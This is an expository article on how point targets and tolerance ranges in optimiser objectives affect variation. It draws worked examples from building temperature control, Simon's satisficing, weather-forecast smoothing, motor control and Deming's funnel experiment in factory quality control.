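# Point targets and tolerance ranges in objectives for optimisers

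## What is a point target, and what is a tolerance range?

An objective is a rule that scores the things a system might do or bring about. It has a point target if one exact value scores best and any departure from it counts as a loss. It has a tolerance range if a set of values all score equally well and loss begins only outside that set. A machinist told to cut a rod to 10 mm has a point target, while one told that anything from 9.9 to 10.1 mm will do has a tolerance range. The choice between them also comes up in process control, conservation and the training of software agents, and it affects how much variety remains after a system has acted.

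Suppose one control system sets the temperature of 1,000 rooms, each with one occupant, and the occupants like different temperatures. The system is an optimiser, meaning that it selects actions or outputs by how well they score on an objective. Its designers can write the objective as a loss, which the system minimises, or as a reward, which it maximises. Reversing the sign turns one into the other. Some optimisers calculate the best action from a model of the building. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that brought more reward.

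Real occupants disagree this much. *A Comprehensive Survey about Thermal Comfort under the IoT Paradigm* gives a standard deviation of up to 2.6 °C in the temperatures people at rest prefer. If preferences follow a bell curve with that spread and all 1,000 rooms are kept at the average preferred temperature, about 300 occupants have a room within 1 °C of the temperature they prefer.

### One instruction, several objectives

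Suppose the building's manager says "keep it at 20 degrees". The words leave open what 20.5 degrees is worth, and a programmer has to decide. One common choice is the squared distance between the room's temperature x and a target t:

L(x) = (x − t)²

The squared loss is zero only at the target t. With t = 20 degrees, the loss is 0.25 for an error of half a degree, 1 for one degree and 4 for two degrees, so large errors dominate but small ones are still penalised. Control engineers call t the setpoint. *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (Krupa, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) uses a squared penalty of this kind as the standard objective for steering a system to a setpoint. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a ventilation controller whose reward penalises only the squared deviation of the room temperature from 22 °C.

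For a tolerance range from a to b, the programmer writes something else:

L(x) = max(0, a − x)² + max(0, x − b)²

Each term is zero until the temperature crosses its edge, so the loss is zero between a and b, and outside that range it equals the squared distance to the nearest edge. Designers of building controllers often leave out the squares. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses plain distance outside a range of 20 to 26 °C, on the grounds that a penalty proportional to the error gives a learning program a continuous signal to follow. Control engineers call aiming for a range "zone control", which Krupa and colleagues define as steering a system to a set of values with no preference among the points inside it.

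A cruder version depends only on whether the temperature is in the range. The reward is 1 if a ≤ x ≤ b and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) uses a comfort reward of this type for a car, which is 0 within one degree of 24 °C and −1 elsewhere. Inside the range, this agrees with the distance formula. Outside it, a freezing cabin and a slightly cool one get the same reward, which matters a good deal for a program that hasn't yet learned to reach the range.

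The fourth shape has only one edge. A landlord who must heat every room to at least 18 °C incurs a loss below 18 °C and none at any higher temperature. One system can use different shapes for different quantities. The ventilation controller with the 22 °C target also has a one-sided limit on carbon dioxide. A separate layer of logic overrides any action that would push the concentration above 1,000 parts per million, and below that limit the reward does not depend on the concentration.

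Designers can also combine a range with a mild preference for its centre c, by adding a small multiple of the squared distance from c to the range loss:

L(x) = max(0, a − x)² + max(0, x − b)² + ε(x − c)²

With a target of 20, a range of 18 to 22, a floor of 18 and ε = 0.05, the same six rooms receive these losses (the yes-or-no reward appears here as a loss of 1 for being outside):

| Room temperature | Squared distance from 20 | Squared distance from the range | Yes or no | At least 18 | Range with mild pull to centre |
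|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 18 °C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 °C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 22 °C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 24 °C | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 |

The hybrid is strictly a point target, since only 20 °C scores a perfect zero, but whether it behaves like one depends on the weights. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024) trains controllers for a simulated data centre with a range of 18 to 27 °C and a bonus that peaks at the midpoint, 22.5 °C. The stated purpose of the bonus is to keep the temperature as far as possible from the edges, which is a sensible precaution when weather and machinery can change it. But with the published settings, the bonus falls from 1 at the midpoint to about 0.02 at either edge, while the first degree outside the range lowers the score by only about 0.12 more.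 Drifting from the midpoint to an edge therefore loses more than eight times as much as going one degree past it, so the objective pulls strongly towards a point even though it includes a range.

*Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices* (2023) treats the best office temperature as an implicit range rather than a single number, and gives a positive reward anywhere in that range. Outside it, the penalty depends on the distance from the range's centre, so the score drops abruptly at the edge instead of falling gradually from zero. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) reports no clear consensus on which of these formulas works best in buildings, and picks the plain-distance version because it balances comfort and electricity use.

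### Satisficing

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used a one-sided threshold to model how people choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he objected to the "economic man" of textbooks, who works out the pay-off of every option and takes the highest. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity. He proposed a "simple" pay-off function with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, and called the boundary between them the "aspiration level", a term from psychology. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon soon afterwards named this way of choosing satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

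Simon gave two reasons why a function might score offers of $16,000 and $25,000 equally, even though a rational seller prefers $25,000. First, offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Second, if extra money matters less and less to the seller, a step from 0 to 1 may be a fair approximation to the seller's true utility curve.

Simon's satisficing threshold applies to the pay-off, not to a raw quantity such as temperature, so a single threshold can set both the lower and upper limits of a tolerance range. Suppose an occupant's pay-off is minus the number of degrees between the room temperature and 20 °C, and the occupant is satisfied with any pay-off of −2 or higher. The occupant is then satisfied with any temperature from 18 to 22 °C.

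Satisficing also includes a tie-breaking rule, which the four formulas lack. A tie-breaking rule decides between options that the objective scores equally. If several options pass, Simon's chooser takes the first passing option it examines. The threshold can also change. Simon suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, and that this would bring the choice close to a unique answer. A satisficer whose threshold keeps rising can therefore end up nearly as selective as someone with a point target.

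### Each room, the average, or the whole building

"Keep it at 20 degrees" also doesn't specify what "it" is. The instruction may apply to every room, the average of the rooms, or the spread of temperatures across the building. The residential controller with the 20 to 26 °C range adds up a separate penalty for each of eight zones, so one cold bedroom increases the total penalty even if the rest of the home is warm.

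*Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) instead simulates an occupant whose discomfort grows with the squared gap between the average daytime indoor temperature and a target 20 °C above the average outdoor temperature. On a day that averages 0 °C outside, a room that stays at 20 °C and a room that spends half the day at 16 °C and half at 24 °C score the same on that term. Applied across the 1,000 rooms, an average target of 20 °C would be met equally well by keeping every room at 20 °C or by keeping 500 at 16 °C and 500 at 24 °C. This is a strict point target for the average, but it allows individual rooms to vary.

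A requirement on the whole distribution might be that at least 800 of the 1,000 rooms lie within their occupants' ranges. For uncertainty about the future behaviour of one system, control engineers have chance constraints, which Krupa and colleagues mention and which permit a certain level of violation. Simon had already distinguished the same possibilities for a chooser who is unsure what will happen. A draft of his paper, Simon (1953), lists rules that require every possible outcome to meet the threshold, the expected pay-off to meet it, or the probability of falling short to be small.

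The final version of the paper extends the threshold to groups. Each member has a pay-off and a minimum, and an option is satisfactory only if it meets every member's minimum. This may be easy if 1,000 occupants each have their own thermostat, but it may be impossible if they share one, and the designer then needs some way to compromise. *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (2023) first works out a comfortable range for each occupant, the temperatures at which "no change" is a more likely answer than "warmer" or "cooler". It then sets a point target for the building by choosing one shared setpoint, the highest temperature on which the most occupants agree.

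### Two things that can become uniform

To homogenise is to reduce variation, and an optimiser can do this to the world it acts on or to its own outputs. Office temperature is an example of the first. *Why the perfect office temperature is a myth* (de Dear, Zhang and Hancock, 2019) reports that operators in Australia and much of the rest of the world hold offices at a uniform 22 °C as standard practice, and that many Australian leases specify this temperature. Offices therefore end up at the same temperature whatever their tenants prefer.

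A controller may have to vary its outputs to keep temperatures uniform. To hold a shaded north room and a sunny south room at exactly 22 °C, it must send them different amounts of heat. If it sent every room the same amount, the temperatures would differ. For a system whose product is the output itself, such as a program that writes text, the question is usually whether the outputs resemble one another.

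A point target can also preserve differences between rooms. If the designers give each room its own target, t₁ for the first occupant, t₂ for the second and so on, the loss (xᵢ − tᵢ)² penalises only each room's drift from its own target. The pressure towards sameness comes from using a single t for every room.

### What makes variation harmless

Variation is harmless when the differences between cases, or over time, cause no loss to the people the objective is meant to serve. Let L be the loss that the designers write down, and hᵢ the loss that occupant i actually bears at each temperature. If hᵢ is zero from 19 to 23 °C, movement within that range is harmless to that occupant, and a formula that penalises it misstates the occupant's loss. If another occupant minds every half degree, that person's h has no flat stretch, and a point target at the right temperature represents their loss correctly.

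There is evidence that many office workers are about equally satisfied across a range of temperatures. *Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?* (Arens, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010) used three databases of occupant satisfaction to compare the three classes of temperature control in international standards, of which class A is the tightest. Occupants were no more satisfied under class A than under the two looser classes, and satisfaction differed little between those two. For these buildings, then, the temperature variation that class A removes seems harmless, and removing it takes more energy.

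The flat stretch lies at different temperatures for different people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting individual and group differences in thermal comfort based on ASHRAE database*, analysed 107,583 observations and found that people at the same indoor temperature report different sensations, and that the temperature they find neutral varies by up to 3.5 °C with the local climate. *OccuReward* (2026) uses the same database to build occupant profiles. Its comfortable range is 23.6 to 27.7 °C for young men and 21.3 to 23.8 °C for elderly women, so a room at 26 °C suits the first group but is too warm for the second. The profile for health-sensitive people has a wide range, 22.1 to 27.9 °C, but a flexibility of only 0.5 °C either way, so a group's range can be wide even when each member tolerates little change.

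The edges a and b are inputs to the formulas, and someone has to choose them. The data-centre controller with the midpoint bonus uses 18 to 27 °C, following guidelines for the equipment. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) uses 20 to 26 °C for a two-zone data centre, the same range that the residential controller uses for people at home.

Statistical shortcuts for finding the right edges of a tolerance range have mostly worked poorly. The standard comfort model, the Predicted Mean Vote, estimates the average sensation of a group and ignores individual differences. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 33% when engineers use it for a specific person. The paper also tests models that group people by demographic traits, personality or similar preferences, and these did no better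 than simple baselines that ignore who the person is. This is a reason to be cautious about demographic profiles like those in *OccuReward*. Models fitted to one person do much better, but they need 60 to 200 survey answers from that person, which means 60,000 to 200,000 answers for the 1,000 rooms.

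## Why does penalising every deviation remove harmless variation?

Suppose the temperatures of the 1,000 rooms follow a bell curve with an average of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and every occupant is equally comfortable anywhere from 16 to 24 °C. Almost all of the variation is then harmless. If a programmer gives every room the target t = 20 and uses the squared loss, the average loss is still 4. All of this loss comes from differences between rooms, because the average temperature is exactly on target.

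To see why, let m be the average temperature and split each room's error into two parts, xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t). Squaring this produces a cross term, which disappears on averaging because the deviations from an average always sum to zero. That leaves

average of (xᵢ − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (xᵢ − m)²

Statisticians call m − t the bias and the last term the variance, so the average squared loss is squared bias plus variance. Arabneydi and Mahajan (2020) prove a version for units with several measurements each in *Team-Optimal Solution of Finite Number of Mean-Field Coupled LQG Subsystems*. The identity also holds for a single room with an uncertain temperature, if expected values replace the averages.

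If the rooms averaged 21 °C instead, the loss would be 1 + 4 = 5. An optimiser could remove the 1 by cooling the whole building by a degree, but it could remove the 4 only by bringing every room to the same temperature.

### How far the optimiser goes

How much of the variance an optimiser removes depends on what it costs to act. Let it shift a room from x to x + u, and let the shift cost ru², where r is the price of effort. For each room it then minimises

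(x + u − t)² + ru²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(x − t)/(1 + r), so the deviation that remains is

x + u − t = [r/(1 + r)] (x − t)

This is the one-variable case of ridge regression, a standard way to fit data while keeping the fitted coefficients small. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, gives the general solution. For a single variable, the solution is the desired correction divided by one plus the penalty weight on effort.

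With r = 0.25, the fraction of each deviation that remains is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so a room at 24 °C ends at 20.8 °C and a room at 20.5 °C ends at 20.1 °C. The optimiser moves every room that isn't at exactly 20 °C, and the standard deviation across the building falls from 2 °C to 0.4 °C. The average loss falls from 4 to 0.8, of which 0.16 is leftover deviation and 0.64 is effort. About 74% of that effort goes on rooms that were already between 16 and 24 °C.

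The optimiser leaves the same fraction of every deviation, r/(1 + r), whether the deviation bothers an occupant or nobody notices it. That fraction depends only on r, the penalty on effort, and a lower penalty makes the rooms more uniform. At r = 4 the building keeps a spread of 1.6 °C, and at r = 0.01 it keeps 0.02 °C. Even with the higher penalty of r = 4, ten rounds of adjustment shrink the spread to about 0.21 °C if the rooms hold their new temperatures between rounds.

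### What a range changes

If a range of 16 to 24 °C replaces the target, a room inside the range already has zero loss. Any shift would add a penalty without reducing the loss, so the best u is 0. For a room outside the range, the earlier calculation applies with the nearest edge in place of the target, so at r = 0.25 the optimiser moves the room 80% of the way to that edge.

The edges lie two standard deviations from the average. A bell curve has 4.55% of its area beyond that distance, so the optimiser adjusts about 46 rooms and leaves the other 954 alone. If correction carries no penalty and stops at the edge, the untouched rooms contribute 0.739 of the old variance and the corrected rooms contribute 4 × 0.0455 = 0.182, for a total of 0.921. The square root is 0.96, so the spread falls from 2 °C to 1.92 °C. At r = 0.25, the corrected rooms stop slightly short of the edge and the spread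 is 1.93 °C.

The difference comes from the slope of the loss at the room's present temperature. The optimiser acts if the first small step reduces the loss by more than the effort penalty it adds. Under the squared loss, a small step towards the target reduces the loss by about 2|x − t| per degree, while the effort penalty barely rises because ru² is flat near zero. The optimiser therefore makes some correction to every room that is off target. Inside a tolerance range the loss is flat, so a small step doesn't reduce it and the optimiser makes no correction.

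Penalising the plain distance |x − t| instead of its square also removes harmless variation. With the same effort cost, the optimiser moves each room up to 2 °C towards the target, and about 683 rooms end at exactly 20 °C. The overall spread, 0.78 °C, is wider than under the squared loss because the outlying rooms get less correction.

A point target can behave like a range when the objective also penalises even small adjustments. If changing a room's temperature adds a penalty of c per degree to the squared loss, the optimiser ignores every deviation smaller than c/2. Fixed costs of adjustment, which are common in factories, have a similar effect.

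### A range in the wrong place

A range protects the variation that falls inside it. The same building with r = 0.25 gives these results:

| Objective for every room | Rooms the optimiser moves | Spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 20 °C | 1,000 | 0.40 °C |
| Range of 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 803 | 0.74 °C |
| Range of 16 to 24 °C | 46 | 1.93 °C |
| Range of 24 to 28 °C | 977 | 0.45 °C |

The last range is four degrees wide, but nearly every room starts below it. The optimiser pushes 977 rooms up towards the lower edge, at 24 °C, and the building ends almost as uniform as it would with a point target. It is also about 3.2 degrees warmer on average. The edge works as a point target for these rooms because the loss rises with every degree below it.

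A misplaced range can therefore do more harm than a sensible point target, so the evidence on who is comfortable at what temperature matters as much as the formula. Arens and colleagues found no gain in satisfaction from the tightest class of temperature control, which is a reason to widen the range in offices. Their result doesn't show where to centre it for a particular group of occupants.

### Targets on rooms and targets on averages

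A point target on the average does not change the spread. Suppose the objective is (m − 21)², the building averages 20 °C, and the penalty on effort is r times the average of uᵢ². By the identity at the start of this section, the average of uᵢ² equals ū² plus the variance of the shifts, where ū is the average shift. Giving rooms different shifts raises that variance without changing the average temperature, so the optimal plan gives every room the same shift. At r = 0.25, all 1,000 rooms warm by 1/(1 + r) = 0.8 °C, and the spread stays at 2 °C.

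This result holds well beyond the example. Arabneydi and Mahajan (2016), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams*, study groups of interchangeable units, where swapping any two changes neither the costs nor how the system behaves. They prove that any quadratic cost for such a group is the sum of a penalty on the individual units and a penalty on the group averages. In their 2020 solution, the best action for each unit is a multiple of its distance from the average plus another multiple of the average itself. If the penalty on individual temperatures is zero, the first multiple is zero and the controller does nothing to pull the units together.

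When wind or solar output drops, a company that manages thousands of electric heaters can free up power for the grid by letting homes cool slightly. Kizilkale, Salhab and Malhamé (2018), in *An integral control formulation of Mean-field game based large scale coordination*, simulated 200 heaters with starting temperatures spread by 1 °C around 21 °C. The goal was to lower the average to 20 °C. The simple method gives each heater a target of 20 °C, which brings every room to that temperature, and therefore the average too. Given that starting spread, about 32 of the 200 rooms begin below 20 °C, and their heaters work harder while the others cut back.

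The alternative in the same paper pulls each heater towards its own starting temperature and towards 17 °C, the lowest temperature that the simulated residents will tolerate. The second pull strengthens until the average reaches 20 °C. This method also achieves the target average, and the rooms stay close to where they started, but they lose some of their variation because they are all pulled towards 17 °C. The paper's equations imply that, random disturbances aside, each room settles a quarter of the way from its starting temperature to 17 °C. A room that began at 22 °C ends at 20.75 °C and one that began at 20 °C ends at 19.25 °C, so three-quarters of the spread remains.

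Designers can also combine a target for the total with a range for each unit. In *Mean Field Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads as Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2025), water heaters follow a signal as a group while each tank stays between 50 and 65 °C whenever possible. The range keeps any one household from getting cold water because the group is following the signal.

### A separate target for each room

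If room i has its own target tᵢ, the optimiser moves it to tᵢ + [r/(1 + r)](xᵢ − tᵢ). As r falls towards zero, the spread of the rooms approaches the spread of the targets, which may be larger than the initial spread. If all 1,000 rooms begin at 20 °C and the occupants' targets have a standard deviation of 2 °C, an optimiser with r = 0.25 raises the standard deviation of the room temperatures from 0 to 1.6 °C.

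Arabneydi and Mahajan's 2020 paper includes a simulation of 30 space heaters in which each room's target is its starting temperature, and a further target is for the average to rise from about 22 to 25 °C. The rooms adjust around their own starting points, and the average falls somewhat short of 25 °C because the individual targets penalise moving away from those points. These targets also preserve any problems with the starting temperatures, but a system that lacks information about each occupant has no better targets to use.

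### Uniform outputs

Squared error can also homogenise the outputs of a system that predicts the world without acting on it. Here the pressure comes from uncertainty instead of effort. Weather forecasting provides a clear case. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, consider a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 and a forecast with standard deviation σ, whose correlation with the truth is ρ. The expected squared error is

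σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest at σ = ρ. If the forecaster can achieve a correlation of only 0.6, the best-scoring forecasts vary 60% as much as the weather does. They have an expected error of 0.64, against 0.8 for forecasts with the same correlation and realistic variation. Below a correlation of 0.5, realistic forecasts score worse than predicting the long-run average every day. Meteorologists call the underlying problem the double penalty: a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place loses once for the storm it missed and again for the storm that didn't happen, so a vague smear of wind scores better.

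In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) compared ten AI weather models with very different designs and found that all those trained on squared error smooth out fine-scale variation. The loss grows with the share of the weather that is unpredictable.

Subich and colleagues changed only the loss function and then retrained GraphCast, a leading AI weather model, for a short period. Their loss separates two questions that squared error mixes together, namely whether the forecast has the right amount of variation at each scale and whether its pattern lines up with the truth. For a single variable it amounts to

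(σ − 1)² + 2 max(σ², 1)(1 − ρ)

which is smallest at σ = 1 whatever the correlation. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the natural variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter ones. The retrained model kept realistic variation down to about 160 km. It predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better and their positions equally well. At still finer scales its longer forecasts had slightly too much variation, which is the opposite fault.

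The new loss is still a point target, since only a perfect forecast scores zero. It preserves variation because a forecast that varies too little now gets a worse score overall. So a designer who needs an exact answer can keep the point target and avoid uniform outputs, provided the target includes the right amount of variation.

### Many features at once

Each room has had one number so far, but a building's records might also include the angle of the blinds, the brightness of the lights and the position of each door. A point target for the full state adds a squared error for every recorded feature, and the optimiser shrinks each deviation by the factor r/(1 + r), whether or not anyone cares about that feature. If the records hold 50 features with equal variance and occupants care about two of them, the other 48 produce 96% of the loss.

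An objective that covers only the task leaves most of this variation in place. Suppose a task requires only that two room temperatures sum to 40 °C. Rooms at 23 and 17 °C satisfy it, so the optimiser does nothing. A full-state target of 20 °C for each room would move them to 20.6 and 19.4 °C at r = 0.25, with no benefit to the task.

Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, show that this is a general property of optimal control. They call a deviation redundant if it leaves the expected cost of finishing the task unchanged, and they prove that, for small deviations in a broad class of problems, the best controller does not correct redundant ones. Correcting them would use effort and, in muscles, add noise, because stronger commands to muscles are less precise. In one simulation, two objects start 20 cm apart and have to stop at the same place, which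 may be anywhere. They always stop close together, but their meeting place varies widely between trials. When the task instead requires their midpoint to be at zero, the midpoint becomes consistent and the distance between them varies.

The same paper compares this with engineering methods that choose one complete path in advance and penalise every departure from it. These penalties add many terms to the objective that the task doesn't need. Todorov and Jordan prove that when a designer shifts weight from one term to the others, the expected cost on that term rises or stays the same. A full-state target can therefore worsen performance on the features that matter, as well as removing variation in those that don't.

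The principle is only partly right as an account of human movement. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* (Osu, Morishige and colleagues, 2015) found that when people practised reaching through a series of points, their hand paths became stereotyped, even where the task didn't require it. *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (Rácz and Valero-Cuevas, 2013) found that people holding an object with three fingers actively controlled variables that were irrelevant to the task. Neither result affects the mathematics, which describes a controller that is optimal for a stated objective. People may also be minimising other things, such as the mental work of choosing a new path each time.

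Ranges leave fewer whole rooms unchanged as the number of features grows. If a room has 50 independent features, each with a 95.45% chance of being inside its range, the chance that all 50 are inside is 0.9545⁵⁰, or just under 10%. The optimiser then changes something in about 900 of the 1,000 rooms, even though it leaves more than 95% of the measurements alone. A designer who wants to leave whole rooms alone has to widen the ranges or drop the features that don't matter.

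### When a range leaves things alone

The result that 954 rooms stay as they were assumes, among other things, that the objective includes a penalty for changing a room's temperature. Without one, every temperature from 16 to 24 °C is equally good, and the optimiser may set all 1,000 rooms to 20 °C, or to 17 °C, without scoring any worse. Its tie-breaking rule then decides how much variety remains. Any positive penalty makes leaving a room unchanged the best choice if it is already in the range.

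The calculation also assumes that a room stays at its present temperature if the optimiser does nothing. Kizilkale and colleagues build this into their model by penalising only heating that differs from the amount needed to hold the starting temperature. Real heating systems use power to keep a room at a constant temperature. In winter, unheated rooms cool to 16 °C, and a controller that acts only at the edge of the range holds them there. The rooms can then all end up at the same temperature, even though the range favours no temperature within it.

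Finally, a range preserves variation only if nothing else in the objective depends on temperature. Suppose the designers add a small penalty of 0.1 per degree for energy use, and changing a room's temperature is not itself penalised. Inside the range, the optimiser can reduce only the energy penalty, so it cools every room to slightly below the lower edge. All 1,000 rooms end at 15.95 °C, where further cooling would add more to the range penalty than it would remove from the energy penalty. Variables that the objective omits can go to extremes for a similar reason, if pushing them there helps with something it includes.

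## What did factory quality control find about exact targets and tolerance limits?

The calculations above assume that a room that is too warm now will still be too warm when the correction takes effect. That assumption fails in many factory processes. A machine cuts one rod slightly long and the next slightly short for no lasting reason, so an error has often gone by the time an operator reacts to it. Quality engineers found that correcting every deviation from a target in these conditions makes the output less uniform, which seems to favour tolerance ranges. They also found that output spread across a whole tolerance range can serve customers much worse than output clustered at the centre, which favours point targets.

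### Common and special causes

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart in a May 1924 memorandum. The chart was a way to distinguish variation due to chance causes from variation due to assignable causes. Georgantzas and Orsini describe chance causes in *Tampering Dynamics* as inherent in a process, and assignable causes as rare events that need immediate action, such as a fault that makes a machine consistently produce defects. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who did most to spread Shewhart's ideas, called them common and special causes. Georgantzas and Orsini attribute 80 to 90% of the variation in products and services to common causes, which only a redesign of the process can reduce.

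A control chart plots measurements in order, with control limits usually set three standard deviations either side of the average. If the process is stable and its results follow a bell curve, about one in 370 falls outside these limits, so a point outside them is a good reason to look for a special cause. Control limits describe how the process behaves, so a process can be stable and still produce results outside the tolerance limits, which describe what the customer can accept.

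Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, uses M&M's to teach the difference between chance variation and special causes. About sixty business students each get a small bag and count the red ones, which stand for defects. Olsen rewards the students with the fewest and scolds those with the most, although none of them could control the number. Three students have secretly received a larger bag, which is a special cause. In the 2003 class, the control chart picked out only one of the three, so a control chart can miss real causes as well as raise false alarms.

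### The funnel experiment

Deming used a funnel to show what happens when people treat common causes of variation as special ones. He credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, a statistician at the Nashua Corporation. Someone aims a funnel at a point on a sheet of paper, drops a marble through it, marks where the marble stops, and repeats. The marble rolls a little differently each time, and the person must decide whether to move the funnel between drops.

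Let zₖ be the resting place of marble k, measured from the target along one line. Let fₖ be the funnel's position and eₖ the marble's random roll, which averages zero, has variance s² and is unrelated to any earlier roll. Then

zₖ = fₖ + eₖ

Deming's first rule is to leave the funnel over the target. Every fₖ is zero, and the variance of the results is s².

Under the second rule, the operator moves the funnel from its present position by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction. The new position is

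fₖ₊₁ = fₖ − zₖ = −eₖ

and the next marble lands at

zₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ

The two rolls are independent, so their variances add, and the results have variance 2s². By correcting for an error that was not going to recur, the operator adds the opposite error to the next drop.

The standard deviation rises by 41%. If the tolerance limits lie three of the original standard deviations from the target, about 27 items in 10,000 fail under the first rule and about 340 under the second. Any correction makes a steady process worse, but smaller corrections do less damage. If the operator moves the funnel by a fraction g of each error, the variance settles at 2s²/(2 − g), which is 1.33s² when g is a half and 1.11s² when g is a fifth.

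The third rule also moves the funnel to the opposite side by the size of the last error, but measures the move from the target instead of the funnel's present position. This gives fₖ₊₁ = −zₖ, so each result is a new roll minus the previous result, and the marble swings from side to side more and more widely. The fourth rule sets the funnel directly over the last resting place, so each result is a new roll plus the previous result, and the marble wanders away. Under both rules the variance after k drops is k × s², so after 100 drops the standard deviation is ten times what it would have been with a fixed funnel. Georgantzas and Orsini compare the third rule to an arms race. Their examples of the fourth include workers who each train the next newcomer, so that small mistakes accumulate.

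They also give a conference-room thermostat as an example of the second rule. Someone comes in from the hallway, feels hot and turns the thermostat down. A later arrival finds the room cool and turns the thermostat up. By the end of the day, the temperature has varied more than it would have if everyone had left the dial alone.

### A range does not cure over-adjustment

Ignoring small errors and correcting only results that break the limits does not avoid this. The Deming Institute lists adjusting a process when a result falls outside its requirements among its examples of tampering. To see why, suppose an operator leaves the funnel alone after any error up to some limit and corrects larger errors in full. If the rolls follow a bell curve, the long-run variance is still 2s², however wide the limit.

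Every correction leaves the funnel at minus the latest roll. A move from position a to position b requires a miss of a − b, and a move back requires a miss of the same size, so the limit permits both moves or neither. If the funnel's positions follow the same bell curve as the rolls, moves in the two directions are equally frequent, so the positions keep following that curve. The funnel's position then has variance s², and the next roll adds another s².

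A wide limit delays the harm. With a limit of three standard deviations, the first correction comes after about 370 drops on average. But that correction moves a well-aimed funnel more than three standard deviations off target. Later corrections leave it off target by smaller amounts, and it can stay that way for a long time.

The operator's mistake is to treat the last error as a forecast of the next one, and the squared loss doesn't cause that mistake. For a funnel at position f, the expected squared error of the next drop is f² + s², which is smallest at f = 0, so an optimiser with a point target and a correct model of the marble would follow the first rule.

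### When correction does work

Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted the result but disputed how often it applies. He argued that the conditions that make adjustment harmful seldom occur in continuous process industries, where engineers have used active control to a target with excellent results for decades. In a chemical plant, for instance, a mixture that is too hot now will usually still be too hot a minute later.

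The funnel model can include drift. Each drop then shifts the marble's average landing point by a random step of variance w, and the steps accumulate. If the marble no longer rolls at all, the second rule is the best possible one, because it cancels all the drift except the newest step.

With both drift and rolling, the best fraction to correct satisfies

g²/(1 − g) = w/s²

When w is 5% of s², g is 0.2. Correcting a fifth of each error holds the variance at 1.25s², while correcting the whole error gives 2.05s². With no correction, the variance keeps growing and reaches 6s² after 100 drops. The right response therefore depends on how much of the current error will persist. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, use simple examples to illustrate more generally that the best scheme depends on the disturbance, how the process responds and the various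 costs.

### Deadbands from the cost of adjusting

Even when an error is lasting, correcting it may cost more than it saves. In 1963 the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins compared chemical processes, where the main cost is being off target, with machine tools, where every adjustment has a large cost regardless of its size. They found that the cheapest policy is a deadband when the process drifts, the loss from being off target is quadratic and each adjustment has a fixed cost, as Del Castillo and Göb (2019) recount in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*. The operator forecasts the next deviation, does nothing while the forecast stays inside the band, and corrects the whole forecast deviation once it falls outside.

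Suppose the machinist's 10 mm rods, with limits of 9.9 and 10.1 mm, lose $100 of value per squared millimetre of error, or $1 at either limit, and stopping the machine to adjust it costs $5. If the machine has a steady offset of d mm and 500 rods left to cut, leaving it alone loses 500 × 100 × d² dollars, which exceeds $5 only when d is more than 0.01 mm. With 20 rods left, the threshold is 0.05 mm. Del Castillo and Göb cite a 1992 result by Crowder with the same pattern, in which the best band widens as the end of a production run approaches because fewer items remain to benefit from an adjustment.

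Now let the machine drift instead, by random steps with variance w, in a run with no fixed end. A band of half-width B lasts about B²/w rods between adjustments, and the average squared error within it is about B²/6. If k is the loss per squared millimetre and C the cost of an adjustment, the total per rod is

kB²/6 + Cw/B²

which is smallest when B⁴ = 6Cw/k. With steps of 0.01 mm, the best band is ±0.074 mm. The machinist adjusts about once in 55 rods, at a total cost of 18 cents per rod, compared with more than $5 for adjusting after every one. Precision about the band itself matters little: one that is 20% too wide adds about 7% to the total.

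B depends on the fourth root of C, so making an adjustment ten times as expensive widens the band by a factor of only about 1.8. Del Castillo and Göb's numerical solutions for a process with two measurements are similar. When the two disturbances are uncorrelated and the relative cost of an adjustment rises from 100 to 1,000, their limit rises from 7.35 to 13.67 and the average interval between adjustments from about 20 items to 62. In their example of silicon wafer polishing, each adjustment costs $1,000 and the best policy makes about 24 adjustments per 100 wafers.

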